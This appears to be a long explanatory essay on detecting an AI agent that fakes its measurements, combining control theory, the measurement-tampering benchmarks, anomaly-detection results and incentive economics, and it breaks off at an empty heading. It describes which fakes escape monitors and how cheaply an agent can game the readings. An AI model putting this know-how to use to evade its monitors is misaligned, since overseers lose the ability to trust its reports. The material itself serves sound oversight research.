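In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) asked what any monitor could achieve in systems such as power grids and water networks if the attacker knew everything about the system. They gave a condition that a designer can check in advance: an attacker's input goes unnoticed exactly when the undisturbed system, started from some state, could have produced the same readings. A monitor that raised an alarm at those readings would also raise a false alarm whenever the undisturbed system produced them.

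How hard this condition is to meet depends on what the monitor uses. A static monitor checks only whether readings taken at the same moment are consistent. It can't detect an input that changes the system's state, because the sensors then correctly report a state the system could have been in anyway. In the warehouse, every pair of camera and scale readings fits some number of parts and boxes, so readings of 1 and 0.28 are consistent. They are suspicious only because the overseer knows that the warehouse has no empty boxes when nothing is faked.

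A dynamic monitor uses the system's equations and the whole log. If it isn't given the starting state, some input can go undetected if and only if the system has an invariant zero, which is a value of z at which the rank of P(z) falls below n + m. With an invariant zero, something inside the system can change in a particular pattern while every reading stays at zero. A designer can calculate the invariant zeros before installing anything, and finding one is a reason to change the sensors. The warehouse has no invariant zeros when all three of its signals are used.

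Some monitors also inject a secret test signal and check that the system responds as it should. This can expose an intruder who plays back old recordings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a linear system, an input that would have gone unnoticed without the test still does, because the response to the test signal is added to everything else. Random noise doesn't expose such inputs either, and it also hides small disturbances that the monitor would have caught without noise.

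In the security literature, the operator usually knows the legitimate control inputs and can subtract their effect, so only the attack is unknown. For the overseer of an AI agent, the agent's honest work is usually another unknown input, so the overseer needs at least one more signal than a power grid operator would need against the same tampering.

### What the starting state is worth

The condition is much harder for an input to meet if the overseer knows the system's initial state, because fewer innocent explanations remain. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that left-invertibility is then enough for detection, and invariant zeros no longer matter. *Structural Invertibility and Optimal Sensor Node Placement for Error and Input Reconstruction* (2019) notes that invertibility lets an observer reconstruct the unknown input, but guarantees that the observer can also reconstruct the state only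 if the observer knows the initial state.

The vault with the single display shows the difference. Suppose the overseer has a reliable record of the guarding, so tampering with the display is the only unknown input. The system is then left-invertible, but it has an invariant zero at 0.5, the fraction of the diamond's security that survives each hour. An overseer who inspected the vault at the start can recover all the tampering, but without that inspection, the overseer may be unable to tell some tampering from a different starting level of security.

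The second overseer's estimate can still improve with time. Breukelman and colleagues describe what happens to the error from a wrong guess about the starting state. It vanishes immediately if there are no invariant zeros, fades if all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and persists if any is 1 or larger. Here the error halves every hour. If the overseer's guess about the initial security was off by 1, its estimate of tampering effort is off by 1 for the first hour but by only 0.06 four hours later.

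Knowing even part of a system's starting state helps. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, give the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that has just been switched on. The operator may not know its position but does know that its speed was zero, and an intruder can't alter that fact because it didn't come from a sensor. Each such fact rules out the innocent explanations that contradict it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the operator knows the whole starting state, the only inputs that go unnoticed are those that don't change the output at all. They also show that some inputs can stay hidden for a while but not indefinitely, which is a reason to keep watching even when the first readings look normal.

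For an overseer worried about faked readings, an input that changes no output is harmless only if the overseer knows how much honest work the agent did. Otherwise, the agent can still swap a part for a box without changing the camera's count. Counting the shelves by hand before the agent starts is therefore useful, but the overseer still needs the scale.

All of this assumes that somebody has the equations. Breukelman and colleagues show how to use recordings of past inputs and outputs instead. When the readings contain no noise, their method recovers later inputs under the same conditions on the invariant zeros as a method that uses the model, and the overseer can check those conditions from the recordings. However, the recordings must include known and sufficiently varied values of every input. In the warehouse, somebody would have to shelve varying numbers of empty boxes on purpose and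 record each number.

### Setting the alarm

Real readings are noisy, so two instruments will rarely agree exactly even when neither reading is faked. Engineers use a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the model's prediction. In a warehouse without boxes, the camera and the scale should agree, so a natural residual is the camera's reading minus the scale's.

Suppose each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the gap is then √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The gap of 0.72 in the example is about five standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million checks.

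Smaller amounts of faking are harder to catch. The overseer has to choose a threshold for the gap, and a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets more tampering through. With one check an hour, the choices look like this:

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | Gap that triggers the alarm | False alarms | Bias missed half the time | Bias caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
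| 2 | 0.28 | One every two days | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.42 | One a month | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.57 | One every 3.6 years | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.71 | One every 400 years | 0.79 | 1.04 |

A threshold of three standard deviations would catch the bias of 0.8 in 98% of checks, and a threshold of five in only 54%. The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm every two days is tolerable if somebody walks over and looks at the shelves, but probably not if the alarm shuts down the warehouse.

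Because boxes stay on the shelves, the overseer can also average the readings. Over a day of 24 checks, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 0.03. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the overseer would catch even a bias of about 0.1 half the time, and get a false alarm about once every two years. But averaging delays detection, and it wouldn't correct a scale that always reads 0.1 too high. The overseer can also tell how many boxes there are much more easily than when they were put there. The hourly estimate of new boxes has a standard deviation of 0.22, more than the 0.2 that the agent added.

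The bias that escapes notice stays the same size however large the reading is. At the monthly false-alarm rate, an undetected bias of 0.47 is nearly half of a camera reading of 1 but less than 0.5% of a reading of 100. An agent that minimised energy and was judged on the camera alone would fake 80 of those 100 parts, so even a crude comparison with the scale greatly reduces how much it can fake unnoticed when the numbers are large, provided the noise doesn't grow with them.

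The calculation is more complicated for systems with many interacting parts, but it has the same form. In *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011) design filters that turn a network's readings into residuals. They describe these filters as one part of a statistical monitor, along with hypothesis tests and Kalman filtering, which tracks a system's state by weighing the model's predictions against noisy readings.

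### Detectors that read the plan

A residual can't detect full faking. If the agent puts sand in its boxes, both instruments read 1 and the residual is zero. To detect the faking, an overseer needs information from outside the signals. One possible source is a model that predicts the readings from the agent's proposed actions, like the predictor in the vault.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using this model to separate cases where it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted readings agree with one another in ordinary cases because they all reflect the same diamond, and in tampering cases because someone designed them to agree. If these two explanations correspond to different processes inside the model, a detector trained only on ordinary cases might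 flag the tampering cases as abnormal.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments on this idea. It introduces four text datasets, each with an outcome and several measurements of it. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted part is broader and includes fake positives, where every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. The detector can train on both parts but isn't given the true outcomes in the untrusted part, because a real overseer wouldn't know them either.

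| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | Programs built from simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns its target profit | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | Stories in simple language |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Positive emotion, predictions and film references in an edited version | A limited set of conditions |
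| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | Functions of at most four lines |

Roger and colleagues started with language models that had learned to predict the measurements and tried several ways of extracting the outcome from them. Most of these methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The consistency probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. The researchers hoped it would also recognise successful attempts. The dirtiness probe learns to tell trusted good results from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes look less like the trusted cases than genuine successes do. A third kind of probe learns from the trusted cases after the researchers erase the direction in the model's activity that encodes whether all the measurements are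 good. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model but leaves out the overall verdict on untrusted cases where every measurement is good, so the model has less reason to base that verdict on tampering.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake (the AUROC). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the diamond dataset, the consistency probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The methods did about as well on programs that used tricks left out of the training data. But the theory behind exclusion fine-tuning probably doesn't explain its result, since a version without a key part of the method scored 0.90.

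The other datasets were harder. The consistency probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. The consistency probe also beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no technique beat them on function correctness. One possible reason, according to Roger and colleagues, is that failed tampering leaves strong evidence only in the diamond and story datasets. If an agent hacks one of two cameras, the pictures conflict, whereas a function that passes three tests and fails two may just have an ordinary bug.

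An AUROC of 0.93 can still mean many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake successes followed normal curves with the same spread, their averages would be about 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 5.1 for the gap in the warehouse. To miss only 5% of the fakes, the overseer would then have to flag about a third of the real successes. The actual scores may not follow these curves, and Roger and colleagues found that an overseer can choose a sensible threshold without knowing any true outcomes. They fitted two overlapping normal curves to the unlabelled scores on the diamond dataset and aimed to miss 5% of the fakes. The consistency probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%.

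The benchmark's examples are also fixed, so it doesn't test an agent that learns which kinds of tampering the detector misses. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the forum post about this work, raised the more basic objection that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. With only one measurement, the consistency probe has no disagreements to learn from, like the overseer who has only the camera.

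Later experiments used "quirky" language models, which researchers trained to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The detector has to notice when the model is answering in Bob's way, without labelled examples. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for models based on Mistral 7B. When EleutherAI repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, detection was much worse on everything except arithmetic, and *mad research update 2* calls these results discouraging. The new model still behaved in the two intended ways, but its internal activity differed less between Alice and Bob, and the size of this difference explained detection performance well.

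In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that the techniques may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. A detector validated on one model may therefore fail on another.

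### Can a detector always tell the difference?

These failures might mean only that the methods are immature, or they could reflect a deeper problem that the Alignment Research Center raises in its post on distinguishing mechanisms. Even if tampering always works through a different mechanism from honest success, there may be no efficient way to tell which mechanism produced a given result.

The post's closest example involves Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, divides the result by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for some a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its prime factors, all happen to divide 560,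 which is one less than 561. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself.

Suppose people know about primes only through Fermat's test, and ask an AI to find a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. A search for plans with good camera footage could similarly return a plan that fakes it. The prediction model would have no internal record that the footage was fake, just as the calculation in Fermat's test has no step that reveals the factors of 561.

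There are better tests for primes than Fermat's. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number below n, other than 1 and n − 1, whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, no such number exists. For 561, the test can turn up 67, whose square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. But Fermat's test gives no obvious way to find the better one, and mathematicians lacked such a test until the 1970s. An AI's training might likewise produce a good predictor of camera footage without producing any way to recognise tampering.

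The post's author knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known method can efficiently tell them apart. That is only weak evidence that no such case exists, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for one. The author guessed a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

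If no efficient procedure can tell whether a reading was faked, rewarding a model for honest answers about tampering can't succeed, because training has no such procedure to find. Researchers who study the model's internal workings would face the same obstacle.

The linear theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the overseer knows the system's equations and has listed every input. If the readings determine the agent's inputs, a few matrix multiplications recover them, so the overseer only has to check whether the readings contain enough information. In other problems, the hard part is finding a quick procedure that uses the information. For example, the number 561 contains all the information needed to decide whether it is prime, but a quick test still has to be found. A learned detector doesn't require the equations or a list of inputs, but it comes with no guarantee about what it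 will catch. An overseer who can model part of the system, such as how a box affects a scale, should use a residual for that part and a learned detector for the rest.

The Alignment Research Center considers three ways to proceed if some mechanisms can't be told apart, one of which is to make tampering harder than the task. According to its post, sensors would need only to leave enough evidence for people to judge whether a recorded set of actions and observations might involve tampering, even if that evidence didn't prove it. People could then reject anything that looked avoidably odd.

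Another approach is to make sensors secure enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident, and then detect agents that are trying to tamper. Sampling random actions, as in the estimates of reachable sets, is a reasonable way to check whether accidental tampering is possible. It is harder to show that whatever proposes a tampering plan must differ detectably from whatever proposes an honest one. A plan might also simply be to build a second agent and leave the tampering to it. The post's reply is that the second agent would then have to try to tamper, so a method that detects trying might be extended to cover it.

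The remaining possibility is to rely on the AI knowing what is going on, and to verify that it does. Developers could, for example, track how hard it is for a model to answer honest questions about its surroundings, and treat growing difficulty as a warning. The post suggests that a case like Fermat's test may be possible only because being prime has little internal structure for a model to represent. By contrast, a model that accurately predicts a room with a diamond in it has to track where the diamond is, what is touching it and who could pick it up.

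## Choosing and arranging signals that are costly to fake

An overseer who can't detect every fake can still rearrange the system so that faking takes more effort than honest work. The overseer can remove one of the agent's inputs, add a signal, weaken the link between an input and a signal, measure in ways the agent can't predict, or change how much each signal counts. Control theorists have mostly studied such choices for the opposite purpose, to give controllers more influence. Economists have studied them for employees, suppliers and website owners, who often find ways to improve their numbers without improving anything else.

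### Taking away an input

In the invented warehouse, an agent with both empty boxes and sand can fake the camera and floor scale readings together with an energy of 0.45, compared with 1.0 for honest work. If it loses either tool, it can no longer fully fake the pair. Removing the boxes is better for the overseer than removing the sand, because the camera's count then equals the stock. Removing only the sand leaves the camera as easy to fake as before, so the overseer has to keep reading both instruments.

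But the agent may need the tool for its work. If parts arrive in boxes, the robots have to handle boxes, so the overseer may have to settle for a rule that the robots shelve only boxes the supplier has sealed.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found that an employer should restrict employees' private business on company time most when their useful work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a reason to keep selling, but a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no comparable reason to stay on task, so restrictions can substitute for rewards. By the same logic, AI agents whose results are hard to measure should have the fewest tools.

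They also found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first worker. In the warehouse, one agent could store parts and be rewarded for the number it stores, while another checks them for damage and gets no reward for speed.

### Adding a signal that responds differently

Suppose the overseer adds nine cameras beside the first. They all cover the same shelves, so each counts v + b, and one empty box raises all ten readings. The matrix CR has ten identical rows, so its rank is still 1, and making all ten cameras read 1 still takes an energy of 0.25. If each camera has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging the readings reduces the noise to 0.03, but the average still counts parts and boxes together.

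One scale helps the overseer more than the nine extra cameras, because it responds to boxes differently than the cameras do, which lets the overseer solve for the stock. If the scale is as noisy as a camera, boxes can't bias the resulting estimate, though its standard deviation is 0.11, slightly worse than with a single camera.

Copies do help against tampering that the agent has to repeat for each copy. If the agent could fool a camera only by taping a photograph over the lens, it would need ten photographs to fool ten cameras. If each photograph took as much effort as a box, the faking price would rise to 2.5, and the agent would earn 71% of the reading, up from 20%.

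It also helps to choose signals that respond to the agent's actions much as the outcome does. Yan and colleagues found that steering nodes independently takes more energy when the nodes occupy similar positions in a network. For example, the weight on a shelf depends on much the same actions as the stock does, whereas anything that can write to a stock database can change an entry in it.

### Choosing from many possible sensors

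An overseer with many possible sensors needs a way to compare combinations of them. In *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014) studied this problem for actuators, the devices through which a controller acts, and noted that all their results have counterparts for sensors. They compared several ways of reducing a matrix called a Gramian to one number. For sensors, this is the observability Gramian, which describes how strongly each part of the state affects the readings.

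If we leave out temperature, the camera's response to parts and boxes in the warehouse is given by the row c = (1, 1), and the scale's by c = (1, 0.1). For a single set of readings, the Gramian is the sum of c′c over the chosen sensors. The table compares adding a second camera with adding a scale.

| Measure | What it describes | Two cameras | Camera and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Average visibility over all directions | 4 | 3.01 |
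| Rank | Number of visible directions | 1 | 2 |
| Log-determinant | Combined visibility, as a volume | −∞ | −0.21 |
| Trace of the inverse | Average error of the estimates | infinite | 3.72 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | Visibility in the worst direction | 0 | 0.30 |

An overseer who maximised the trace would buy the second camera, even though the scale scores higher on all the other measures. The trace adds up each sensor's own contribution, so it is the same whether or not the sensors provide the same information. This sum is also very easy to maximise, because the overseer only has to score each sensor separately and choose the best.

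For the rank, Summers and colleagues give a formula for the gain from an extra device a when the set S is already in place:

gain = rank(Wₐ) − dim(range(W_S) ∩ range(Wₐ))

The last term is the number of directions the new device shares with the old ones. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 for a second camera and 1 − 0 = 1 for the scale.

The rank, the log-determinant and the negative of the inverse's trace are submodular, which means that they have diminishing returns. Adding a sensor to a small set improves the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Finding the best set is still NP-hard, so no efficient method can be expected to solve every large case. But a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the sensor with the largest gain, comes with a guarantee. For k sensors,

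(best score − greedy score) / (best score − score with no sensors) ≤ ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

so the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement. It usually does much better. Summers and colleagues used it to choose 7 of 25 actuators in 500 random systems, and each time its choice beat at least 99.5% of the alternatives. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. In their model of the European power grid, there were about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to place ten power links.

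The smallest eigenvalue, which describes the worst case, isn't submodular. In one example, an actuator raised it by 0.001 when added to a set of one and by 0.033 when added to a larger set. A greedy search could therefore miss a device that becomes valuable only in combination with others.

Summers and colleagues want a controller to have as much influence as possible, but an overseer deciding which tools to leave with an agent wants to limit the agent's influence through tampering. An agent with no tools has the least influence, so the overseer also has to put a value on the tools. If each tool contributes a fixed amount to the agent's work, the overseer can subtract these amounts from a submodular measure of tampering. The result is still submodular, so efficient methods exist for minimising it.

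The overseer would also care more about the Gramian's largest eigenvalue than its smallest, because the largest sets the minimum energy needed for any fake of a given size. With boxes and sand, the largest eigenvalue of the tampering Gramian for the two readings is 4.42. Making both instruments read 1 is a change of squared length 2, so faking it takes at least 2/4.42 = 0.45 units of energy. The actual energy is almost exactly this minimum because the honest-looking readings happen to lie close to the direction in which this agent can most easily move the readings.

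The faking price itself doesn't have diminishing returns. Its reciprocal measures how easily the agent can fake both instruments, and it is 0 with boxes alone, 0 with sand alone and 2.2 with both, so the second tool adds far more than the first. Sensors can behave the same way. A camera alone has a faking price of 0.25, but adding it to the scale when the agent has only boxes raises the price from 25 to infinity. The overseer therefore can't rely on the greedy guarantee for the quantity that matters most. With 20 candidate signals, a computer can calculate the price of all of the roughly one million combinations. With hundreds, the overseer could use the log-determinant to shortlist sets of signals and then calculate the price of each set on the list.

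### Weakening the coupling

Suppose that the agent has no sand, but the seal under the scale is imperfect. A new input, u₃, pushes on the scale with gain g:

s(t+1) = s(t) + gu₃(t)

scale = v + 0.1b + s

A gain of 1 makes the input as effective as sand, and a gain of 0 means that the seal is perfect. To make both instruments read 1 without storing a part, the agent needs one empty box, which costs 0.25 over four hours. The box supplies 0.1 of the scale's reading, so u₃ has to supply the other 0.9. This takes a total effort of 0.9/g, or 0.225/g an hour, and an energy of 4 × (0.225/g)² = 0.2025/g². The faking price for the pair is therefore

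0.25 + 0.2025/g²

The earning price is still 1.0. Faking takes more energy than honest work only if 0.2025/g² exceeds 0.75, which requires g to be below 0.52. At that threshold, an agent that minimises energy still fakes half of the reading. For it to earn 90%, the price ratio K has to be 9, which requires g to be below about 0.15.

| Gain g | Faking price, scale alone | Faking price, camera and scale | Share earned with both |
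|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 0.15 | 7.7 | 9.25 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 81 | 99% |
| 0 | 25 | none high enough | 100% |

A signal's value depends on how the agent would fake the others. The camera, for example, adds very little when g is near 0.3 and a great deal when g is small. At exactly 0.3, the easiest way to fake the scale is a mix of boxes and pressure that also makes the camera read 1, so checking the camera adds no effort for the agent. At 0.05, pushing on the scale takes so much effort that the agent would pile up empty boxes instead, and the camera would count far too many.

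The 0.52 threshold matters more for an agent that has to choose a single route. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who face an acceptance threshold and can manipulate their features, improve them or do nothing. It finds that they switch between manipulating and improving when the two are equally effective per unit of effort. An agent like this would stop faking once g fell below 0.52, if both routes were certain to succeed. But some people in the model choose a manipulation that takes less effort and might fail over an improvement that would certainly get them accepted. An overseer who wants to deter that gamble needs to keep g somewhat below 0.52.

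### Cancelling tampering before it shows

Instead of weakening a link, the overseer may be able to cancel what passes along it. Control engineers call this disturbance decoupling. A disturbance d enters the system, and the controller looks for a rule for its own input r that stops d from affecting the output:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Er(t) + Ld(t), with r(t) = Fx(t)

In this arrangement the overseer is the controller and the agent's tampering is the disturbance. For each j ≥ 0, the matrix C(A + EF)ʲL gives the effect of the tampering on the readings j + 1 steps later. The rule works if all these matrices are zero, and checking the first n is enough.

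Searching for F directly is awkward because F appears in high powers, so a geometric test is easier. A controlled invariant subspace is a set of states in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely if it starts there. Let V* be the largest such subspace in which every output is zero. A suitable rule exists if and only if all the columns of L lie in V*, a condition that *Fixed poles of the disturbance decoupling problem by dynamic output feedback* (2019) restates. This condition means that the tampering pushes the system only in directions that the overseer can keep from affecting the signals.

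Marro, Ntogramatzidis and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Control Theory in Geometric Terms*, trace controlled invariants to a 1969 paper by Giuseppe Basile and Giovanni Marro. They credit W. M. Wonham and A. S. Morse with introducing a related tool, the controllability subspace, in a 1970 paper on decoupling. Because Marro co-wrote the 1969 paper, this is not a neutral account of who came first.

In the original warehouse, the test fails at once. An empty box raises the camera's count at the next reading, before the overseer can respond. Now suppose that boxes have to wait in a loading bay for an hour before they reach the shelves. With q as the number waiting,

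q(t+1) = u₂(t)

b(t+1) = b(t) + q(t) + r(t)

An overseer who sees the bay can set r = −q by having somebody remove the boxes as they leave the bay, so that no tampering reaches the camera. This is possible because the delay gives the overseer time to act between the agent's action and the reading.

The method requires knowing the state. If parts pass through the same bay, the overseer has to tell them from empty boxes, and anyone who can do that could count the parts there instead. The method is more promising for a log file. If edits wait in a queue, a program can discard those that didn't come from the logging service without knowing whether the entries are true. Engineers usually want a disturbance to have no effect, but an overseer has to let honest work affect the signal, or the overseer will learn nothing from it about the agent.

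### Measurements the agent can't predict

An overseer might try to save effort by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to read the camera or the scale. Whether this helps depends on what happens after a bad reading. If one failure would get the agent switched off, it has to be able to satisfy both instruments, which it can't do with boxes alone. But if the agent receives a reward proportional to the reading and cares only about its average reward, the coin toss is equivalent to an average of the two instruments, v + 0.55b, and doesn't make the bad signal any better. K is then 0.83 and the agent earns 45% of the reading, compared with 96% if the overseer always used the scale.

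Surprise inspections by a person work for a different reason, since the agent can't fake the count at all. If the overseer counts the stock on the shelves by hand on a random 10% of days, an agent that fakes every day has a 96% chance of being caught within 30 days. But an agent that can find out the schedule will behave well on inspection days and fake on the others.

The overseer could also keep a signal secret. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), people can estimate only part of the scoring rule. If w is the rule's true list of weights, they act as if it were Πw, where the matrix Π keeps the part they can learn about and removes the rest. In the warehouse, an agent that didn't know about the scale would optimise for the camera and fake 80% of the camera's reading, and the scale's reading would reveal the faking.

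People don't respond to the hidden part of a rule, so a secret scale won't encourage the agent to fake its reading, but it won't encourage honest work either. A capable agent may also work out that something else is measuring it once the overseer punishes it for something that only the scale could have revealed.

### How much each signal should count

Sometimes the overseer has to keep a poor signal but can decide how much depends on it. Holmström and Milgrom's model covers an agent with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Let V₁ and V₂ be the value of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Let q₁₁ and q₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and q₁₂ how much work on one makes the other harder. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement and r is the agent's aversion to risk, the best reward per unit of the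 measured task is

β = (V₁ − V₂q₁₂/q₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(q₁₁ − q₁₂²/q₂₂)]

Suppose V₁, V₂, q₁₁ and q₂₂ are all 1, q₁₂ is 0.5, and there is no noise. Then β is 0.5, so even a perfect measurement should get only half the weight that the task's value alone would justify. If the unmeasured task were worth three times as much, β would be −0.5, and the employer should discourage the measured task.

In the model, it can also be best to offer no performance reward. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a home remodelling contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the client should pay a fixed fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's effort toward speed. This assumes that contractors enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as the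 client asks. An overseer would need some reason to think that an AI agent will also work without a reward and divide its effort as asked.

Neglecting an unmeasured task differs from tampering with a measure, but the same mathematics applies to both. In a footnote, Holmström and Milgrom observe that wasteful manipulation of the measure could replace random error in their model, and that with suitable manipulation costs the best incentives would be exactly the same. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) extends the theory to show that rewarding a poorly measured dimension more strongly only encourages gaming, so an employer does better to appoint a manager who cares about that dimension more than the employer does.

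#### The angle between the measure and the goal

The economist George Baker described distortion as an angle. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version. Let h list how much each of the agent's actions adds to the outcome, and let p list how much each adds to the signal. The agent's reward is β times the signal, and its cost is half the sum of its squared actions. It therefore chooses the actions βp. The weight that produces the greatest value, after subtracting the agent's costs, is

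β* = (h · p)/(p · p) = (|h|/|p|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The first factor corrects for scale, since a signal that moves a lot in response to little real work should carry a small weight. The second is about direction. If the arrows are at right angles, rewarding the signal does nothing for the outcome.

For the warehouse, h = (0.5, 0), because only storing adds parts. The camera has p = (0.5, 1), which gives an angle of 63° and a best weight of 0.2. The scale has p = (0.5, 0.1), which gives an angle of 11° and a best weight of 0.96.

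*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that with the best weight and an agent that doesn't mind risk, the arrangement achieves a share cos²θ of the greatest possible value. In the warehouse, this share is 20% for the camera and 96% for the scale. An energy-minimising agent earns the same share of each reading, K/(1+K). The shares match because only one action changes the outcome and it moves the signal by the same amount. Under those conditions, both formulas compare the squared effect of honest work with the squared effect of everything the agent can do, so Baker's angle and the price ratio describe the same quantity.

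Budde's main result is that the angle depends on the agent's costs as well as on the signal. If the cost of the actions a is a′Qa, the share becomes

(h′Q⁻¹p)² / [(p′Q⁻¹p)(h′Q⁻¹h)]

The paper misprints the last Q⁻¹ as Q, but its worked example uses the correct form. In that example, a signal responds equally to a useful action and a useless one. It achieves half of the possible value when doing one action doesn't affect how hard the other is, but three quarters when doing one makes the other easier. An overseer who ignores what the agent finds easy can therefore badly misjudge a signal.

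Gibbons also concludes from Baker's work that a signal can correlate closely with the outcome and still be a bad one to reward. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but rewarding earnings encourages managers to neglect the long run. If an overseer tested the warehouse camera before rewarding anyone for its count, the count would correlate almost perfectly with the stock, because nobody would yet have a reason to shelve empty boxes.

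With two signals, the overseer can choose weights that make the combined score point in the same direction as the outcome. In the warehouse without sand, a weight of 10/9 on the scale and −1/9 on the camera cancels the effect of the boxes completely. This is the same formula that recovers the stock from the two readings. The negative weight makes sense because, for a given scale reading, a higher camera count means more boxes and fewer parts. When the agent can also push on the scale with gain g, the best weights are

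scale: 0.9/(0.81 + g²), camera: 1 − 0.9/(0.81 + g²)

At g = 1 the two weights are almost equal, and at g = 0.3 the camera gets no weight. The resulting score has exactly the price ratio that the table gives for camera and scale together, so a well-chosen average protects the overseer as much as requiring both readings does.

The weights that predict best may not encourage the best behaviour. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) illustrates this with a university committee that wants to admit students with research ability, but also wants applicants to improve that ability while they compete for places. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates improvement from gaming in the same way as the warehouse example, with a quadratic cost of effort. Changing a feature that causes the true result counts as improvement, and changing any other feature counts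 as gaming.

#### Committing to use less of the data

Lowering the weight on the camera makes the warehouse agent put up fewer boxes, but it also stores fewer parts, so the reading is still 80% fake. The result is different when the thing that the overseer wants to measure exists without any reward. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this case. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance, and their owners can raise their apparent relevance. The search engine observes

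x = η + mβγ

where η is the site's true relevance, γ is its owner's skill at gaming, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is the weight that the search engine puts on x. The ranking is βx plus a constant. When relevance and gaming skill are uncorrelated and the constant is well chosen, the average squared error is

(1 − β)²σ_η² + m²β⁴σ_γ²

with σ_η² and σ_γ² as the variances of relevance and gaming skill. The first term is the error from paying too little attention to x, and the second is the error from gaming. When m and both variances equal 1, the possible policies compare as follows.

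| Policy | Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the data as if nobody gamed them | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep re-estimating until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the data completely is as bad as ignoring them. Re-estimating removes most of the error, but the best policy puts even less weight on the data. The reason, following Frankel and Kartik, is that at a weight of 0.68 the search engine already makes the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. Lowering it also reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably more informative.

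This policy is hard to keep to because a weight of 0.59 makes the data good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and an overseer who then raises the weight sets off more gaming. A scoring program that automatically refits itself to recent data will drift toward 0.68, so the overseer would have to prevent that drift.

Gaming makes the data less informative only because agents differ in how much they game, in ways the overseer can't see. An overseer who knew that the warehouse agent always fakes exactly 80% of the camera's reading could divide the count by five to recover the true count. Frankel and Kartik also warn that their conclusion can reverse if the overseer values gaming skill itself.

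#### Cutoffs

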